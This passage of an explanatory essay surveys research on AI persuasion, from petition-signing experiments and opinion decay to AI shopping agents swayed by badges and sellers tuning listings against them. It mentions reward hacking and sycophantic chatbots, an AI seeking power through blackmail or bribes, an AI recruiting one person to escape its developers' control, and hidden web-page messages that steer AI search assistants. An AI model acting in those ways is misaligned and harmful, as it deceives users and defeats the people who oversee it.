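Most of this evidence concerns opinions, which don't reliably predict what people do. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had 14,779 British adults chat about real petitions with models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. The chats raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

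The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and method in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few points, the true correlations could be quite high or negative. Instructions to give facts about the issue were among the best at changing opinions but the worst at producing signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan how they would act and 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies. These differences are modest, much as in A/B tests, and any of the strategies would have worked fairly well.

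Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. A shop's chatbot may likewise do best at getting people who are already interested to order. Saying you like a product is different from ordering it, so a seller who picks the chatbot that gets the highest product ratings may not get the most orders.

The effects on opinion fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants in the expert comparison again, five to ten months after their chats. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The decline seems to slow, since an effect that lost 60% every month would have almost vanished after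 five months. Claude's effect on donations was gone about four and a half months later, when participants got a new £1 to share.

The fading of persuasion over time matters less to a seller than to a political campaign. A campaign needs the new opinion to last until election day, whereas a shop needs it to last only until the customer has paid and the return period has ended. Because the effect can fade after that, a chatbot that persuades someone to order once may not gain a loyal customer.

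Nearly everyone in these experiments was also paid to take part. Participants in the expert comparison earned about £12 an hour and had to exchange at least two messages. Outside an experiment, most people would ignore a chatbot that tried to start a conversation about housing policy or a product. If a chat moves each person about 1.5 times as far as a written message does, as the 2025 comparison suggests, a message that reaches more than 1.5 times as many people has the larger total effect. An ad in a feed might easily reach a hundred times as many people as would agree to talk to a chatbot.

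The exception is when the customer starts the conversation. According to a 2025 measurement cited in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), users asked for a product or service recommendation in about 2% of ChatGPT conversations. These people want advice and will read the answer, as the book shoppers did. But many of them have already decided to buy something, so a chatbot that favours a sponsor will probably affect which seller they choose more than how much they buy.

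## Arguments about what happens when AI systems do the optimizing

Most of the chatbots in these experiments talked to each person once, for 15 minutes or less. Writers on AI risk worry more about systems that talk to the same people for months and learn from millions of conversations. They disagree about how persuasive such systems could become and whether people would adapt in time.

### Faster feedback and longer contact

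Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies AI risk, made an early version of the argument in *Persuasion Tools* (2020), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that he labelled speculation. He thought persuasion tools and the defences against them had both improved, and that it was unclear which had improved more. But he thought the balance might tip towards persuaders because their tools improve with every advance in data and AI.

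One of Kokotajlo's reasons is the speed of feedback. People have learned to resist old tricks partly because propagandists learned slowly, from late and unreliable feedback. A system that learns constantly from a whole population could replace a worn-out trick much sooner. Language models can also estimate traits that used to require a survey, such as a person's ideology, so developers can train a system to change those traits. Kokotajlo also suspected that some strategies work only after a lot of refinement. A particular question, followed by some sympathy and a change of subject, might win over half of a certain group, but no human persuader meets enough similar people to discover this.

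Kokotajlo expected the change to be gradual and fairly small, though he did not rule out something more extreme. He thought even small changes would matter, because a tool that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would be valuable to anyone who makes many requests. He also expected the largest and richest movements to get the best tools, so rival persuaders would not simply cancel each other out. He gave a 5% chance that persuasion would prove a more important problem than AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

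Kokotajlo also thought that chatbots too weak to hold a good conversation might still make good coaches, advising human persuaders during their conversations. The elite debaters who practised with an AI coach did not become significantly more persuasive, but they used it before their conversations rather than during them.

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, was more doubtful in 2021 about existing persuasion techniques. Barnes found the evidence for them mixed and knew of no easy way to influence large numbers of people through short contacts. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democrat from 2011 to 2017. But a friend or spouse probably influences a person's views far more than a canvasser does. Campaigns can't afford to give each voter that much attention, but AI companions, tutors and assistants could make it cheap.

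Barnes gave rough probabilities for this. One scenario was a companion that would form an emotional bond with about half of its users within months and influence their opinions as much as a fairly charismatic partner would. Barnes gave a 30% chance that about $100 million of work could produce one at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. The chance was 15% for a system that half of people would trust above other sources after one conversation, even if warned that it might lie. Barnes called these figures "very made-up". At $20 an hour, $100 million pays for 30 million ten-minute chats, more than 500 times as many as Hackenburg and colleagues used in 2025 to train a model to pick persuasive replies.

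Long contact also helps a persuader because, as Barnes pointed out, the effect doesn't have to be permanent if the person comes back before it wears off. Suppose a chat moves an opinion by 13 points and 60% of the effect disappears each month. If the person chats once a month and every chat works as well as the first, the total effect settles at about 22 points just after each chat and about nine just before the next. Later chats would probably work less well, since someone who already agrees has less room to move. None of the experiments described so far repeated the conversations over months, so the size of this effect is unknown.

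### Vigilance and evolution

Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than is commonly thought. He reasons that listening to others is useful only if listeners can reject most of what would harm them, and that people would have evolved to stop listening if speakers had regularly exploited them. He therefore thinks humans evolved "open vigilance", which means they compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. He argues that propaganda and advertising mostly fail when they go against people's existing opinions, and work best when people have no strong opinion or already lean toward the message.

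Mercier also rejects the idea that people are gullible by default and that vigilance is a superficial addition. He thinks people who can't use their more sophisticated defences fall back on rejecting new claims, so they become stubborn instead of credulous. That would explain why subliminal messages have worked so poorly. It fits less well with the experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which distracted students noticed a self-interested sponsor's name and were influenced as much as if they hadn't noticed it.

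Other sceptics apply a similar argument to AI. People have been trying to manipulate each other, and to avoid manipulation, for as long as they have been able to talk. Natural selection has favoured skill at both, so there should be few easy tricks left that work on nearly everyone. Hardly anyone's survival depended on proving theorems, so human ability at mathematics may be far below what is possible. They therefore expect AI to surpass people at mathematics sooner, and by a wider margin, than at persuasion.

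People's evolved defences against persuasion should be better than their defences against sugar, because speakers were always trying to exploit listeners, while no one in prehistory was designing food to exploit eaters. This weakens Yudkowsky's candy bar objection, which is that natural selection also shaped taste and people still eat too much sugar. A more serious objection is that the defences against persuasion developed against neighbours, who had reputations to protect and only a few listeners, whereas a chatbot can talk to millions of people who never compare what it told them. Natural selection also stops improving a skill when the drawbacks of improvement outweigh the benefits, so human persuasive ability need not be close to the limit. A few salespeople and cult leaders are far more persuasive than most people. Different people fall for different persuaders, so a system that could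 imitate all of them might win over more people than any one of them could.

The evolutionary argument gives good reason to doubt that there are many tricks that work in seconds on almost anyone, and a century of advertising has not found many. The argument is weaker when the persuader has plenty of time and something useful to offer, because people evolved to trust those who have helped them.

### Four conditions for outrunning resistance

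Better optimization would outrun people's resistance only under four conditions:

- Strong messages remain undiscovered. Bing's fat tail shows that rare, large improvements exist, but mostly in how useful a page is. Picking the best of several replies helped the leading chatbots much less than it helped a small one, which suggests that the easiest gains in conversation are already gone.
- Feedback is fast and accurate. It is fast for clicks and fairly fast for purchases. Even very large experiments often can't tell whether an ad caused enough extra purchases to pay for itself.
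- Audiences learn more slowly than the optimizer. This has the best support, since people in the Google and Pandora experiments took far longer to adjust than a typical online test lasts. But some lessons carry over to new ads, and quiz takers began to discount a misleading AI within ten questions.
- Rival persuaders do not cancel each other out. Among established brands they partly do, and Meta and Google sell the same tools to everyone. Cancellation is less likely if a single company controls the assistant that people ask for advice.

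Feedback is probably the hardest of these for a persuader who wants lasting influence. An optimizer can measure clicks at once, but finding out whether a change of mind lasts a year takes a year. It has to rely on a substitute, such as what people say at the end of a chat. Suppose a firm tries 1,000 scripts and measures immediate orders perfectly, and orders have a correlation of 0.2 with customers' satisfaction a year later. If both follow a bell curve, the best script for orders will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average on orders but only about 0.65 above average on later satisfaction. The firm could do about as well on satisfaction by trying two or three scripts, waiting a year, and picking the one with the most satisfied customers.

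The conditions are most likely to all be met when a purchase is quick, cheap and hard to judge afterwards. One example is choosing an unfamiliar e-book from a large catalogue, where a chatbot told to sell almost tripled the sponsors' share. The conditions are least likely to be met for beliefs that people care about and hear disputed every day.

### AI agents that buy

Buyers can use AI too. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, distinguish assistants, which suggest products, from agents, which choose one and ask for approval to buy it. Amazon and Meta already offer both kinds. The paper cites Adobe data showing almost eight times as many visits from AI tools to American shopping sites in the 2025 holiday season as a year earlier, though the starting point was low. An agent could read every listing, ignore countdown clocks and never get tired. Experiments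 so far conflict on whether agents resist sales tactics better than people do.

Some researchers report that the usual tactics fail on AI agents. In *Traditional Marketing Doesn't Work on AI Shopping Agents*, Sabbah and Acar (2026) tested eight common promotions on four models, including, according to Global Retail Alliance, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only product ratings consistently influenced the models as they influence people. Scarcity claims and crossed-out prices had mixed or negative effects. In a short social media post, *Human persuasion tricks may not work on AI agents*, Imas (2026) previewed a similar result from work with two colleagues but gave no figures.

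Others find that agents can be easy to sway. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, gave models pairs of products matched on price, rating and specifications. They added a sales claim to one product in each pair and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The table gives this price increase for headphones.

| Claim added to the listing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
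|---|---|---|---|
| Only a few left | 1.6% | 0 or less | 0% |
| Over 1,000 customers chose it | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| Audio experts recommend it | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |

On a $130 pair of headphones, the 10,000-customer claim was worth about $17 with GPT-4o. Popularity is some evidence of quality, so paying more for a popular product isn't necessarily a mistake, but the models couldn't check the claim. Claude Sonnet's figures are low partly because it reacts strongly to price. Most of the models are older.

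Differences in test design may explain much of the conflict. In *Agentic Marketing*, an experiment registered by Bursztyn, Imas and Jabarian (2026), people and models choose between two lotteries, one of which is strictly better. A model that can do the arithmetic will pick the better one no matter how the other is presented. But when two products are nearly identical, a badge may be the only difference between them. Shops sell many such products, so susceptibility to badges matters in practice, though it costs the buyer little when the prices are also close.

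Only a few of the tests compared agents with people. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, ran more than 80,000 trials on 17 models and had 30 people make the same kinds of choices. They concluded that agents were more susceptible than people on every measure, which is clearly true of most models for ratings. But sales claims and offers shifted people's choices by 9.9 percentage points and the median model's by 8.8, with eight models more easily swayed than people and nine less. The claims moved most models much more when the researchers matched both price and rating, but the study had no human figures for that case.

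Agents may also stop looking too early. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), GPT-4o took an average of 2.6 steps to finish a shopping task when the page had discount or best-seller badges, and 5.9 when it didn't.

Users can correct some of this with a sentence. When Cherep and colleagues told six models that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of the sales claims almost disappeared. But in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) found that agents strongly favoured products in certain positions on the page, and that telling them to ignore position made little difference. The agents were slightly less likely to choose a product marked "Sponsored", but much more likely to choose one with the shop's own "Overall Pick" badge. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, that badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to about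 43%. Shops could therefore sell influence over agents by selling the badge.

### Sellers who optimize against agents

Most of the conditions that are doubtful for people are easier to meet when the target is an AI. Kokotajlo thought the most powerful persuasion tools might work only on AI systems, because an attacker with a copy of the system could experiment on it until it agreed. A seller doesn't need a copy, since anyone can send questions to a public model. Each trial run by Buecheler and colleagues was a short prompt with a one-word answer, which costs well under a cent. Testing a variant on 400 simulated purchases would cost a few dollars, compared with roughly $8,000 of advertising to get 400 real ones.

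Early attempts at this have worked. Buecheler and colleagues scored nine sales claims on GPT-4o, kept the best, and measured it again in new trials so that luck could not inflate the result. The winner supported a price 13.3 percentage points higher than the average claim did. Allouah and colleagues had an AI rewrite one product's description once, without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. Three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but a few raised the share by more than 15 points.

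Sellers may already be writing for machines. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh measured how six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers, changed after ChatGPT appeared. Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite* calls the result measurable evidence that sellers have started to adapt their listings to AI agents. But many sellers now use chatbots to write listings, and that text may suit other chatbots even if the sellers didn't intend it.

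A developer can update all copies of an AI agent at once, which gives agents a great advantage over human buyers, but a trick that works on one copy also works on all the others. Allouah and colleagues found that one update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row of the page to the top. A listing tuned to the old version could lose its advantage as soon as the agent is updated.

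Hidden messages aimed at AI assistants may also work less well when many sellers use them. Buecheler and colleagues cite experiments in which such messages on web pages made AI search assistants promote one seller and disparage others. As more sellers used them, the assistants recommended every product less often. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) suggests that platforms could respond by banning tactics that mislead agents. The paper adds that they could also use what they learn to sell more, for example by showing agents more reviews by other agents if those proved persuasive.

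Even an honest assistant can leave a buyer worse off, as Guo and colleagues show in a theoretical model. An example with invented numbers follows the same logic. A shopper chooses between a good vacuum cleaner at $100, worth $150 to her, and a flimsy one at $50, worth $60. The difference in quality stands out, so she buys the good one and gains $50. Later an assistant also finds a mid-range model at $70, worth $115 to her, and competition lowers the price of the good one to $95. The assistant correctly ranks the good one first and the mid-range one second. Side by side, the two are close in quality and the difference in price stands out, so she buys the mid-range one and gains only $45.

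An agent choosing for her would have bought the better product, and she would have gained $55. But in the model, delegation can also raise prices. Shoppers who give too little weight to quality limit how much the maker of the better product can charge. An agent that weighs quality fully removes that limit.

All of this assumes that the agent works for the buyer. A shop that owns the assistant earns more from some products than from others, and it may influence the choice without disparaging anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to study how an assistant can do this through the questions it asks. An assistant that asks about battery life but not price has already favoured some sellers. Barnes suggested AI filters that separate manipulation from useful information, but these would face the same problem of who pays for them. The company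 behind the ad blocker Adblock Plus has for years charged large advertisers to let through ads that meet its standards. A company that charges users for its filter or agent has less reason to favour advertisers or sellers.

### How far advertising bears on AI risk

The record of advertising is good evidence about one kind of persuasion, in which a known seller sends short messages to people who are paying little attention. Firms with strong incentives have searched for better messages for a century, and their typical gains are small. That makes it less likely that an AI system could find a slogan or image that controls almost anyone who sees it.

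Online advertising is good evidence of what happens when software optimizes a measure, because ad systems set to maximize purchases often targeted people who were going to buy anyway. AI researchers call similar behaviour reward hacking. Developers who train a chatbot on users' approval should expect the same problem, since telling people what they want to hear is often easier than helping them.

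The record contains much less evidence about long relationships. No advertiser has been a customer's tutor, confidant and secretary at once, and an assistant that is right about many small things earns trust that an ad never had. Advertising is also no guide to threats, bribes, blackmail or impersonation, which an AI system seeking power could combine with ordinary argument. On the other hand, most advertising concerns choices that people hardly care about, and if Mercier is right, persuasion should have smaller effects on decisions that matter to them.

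An advertiser needs a good average result, while a system trying to escape its developers' control might need the help of only one person. If each of 1,000 people had an independent 0.1% chance of agreeing to help, the chance that at least one would agree would be about 63%. A sales campaign with the same success rate could easily lose money. But anyone who refused could report the system's request, a risk that an advertiser doesn't face when shoppers ignore an ad.
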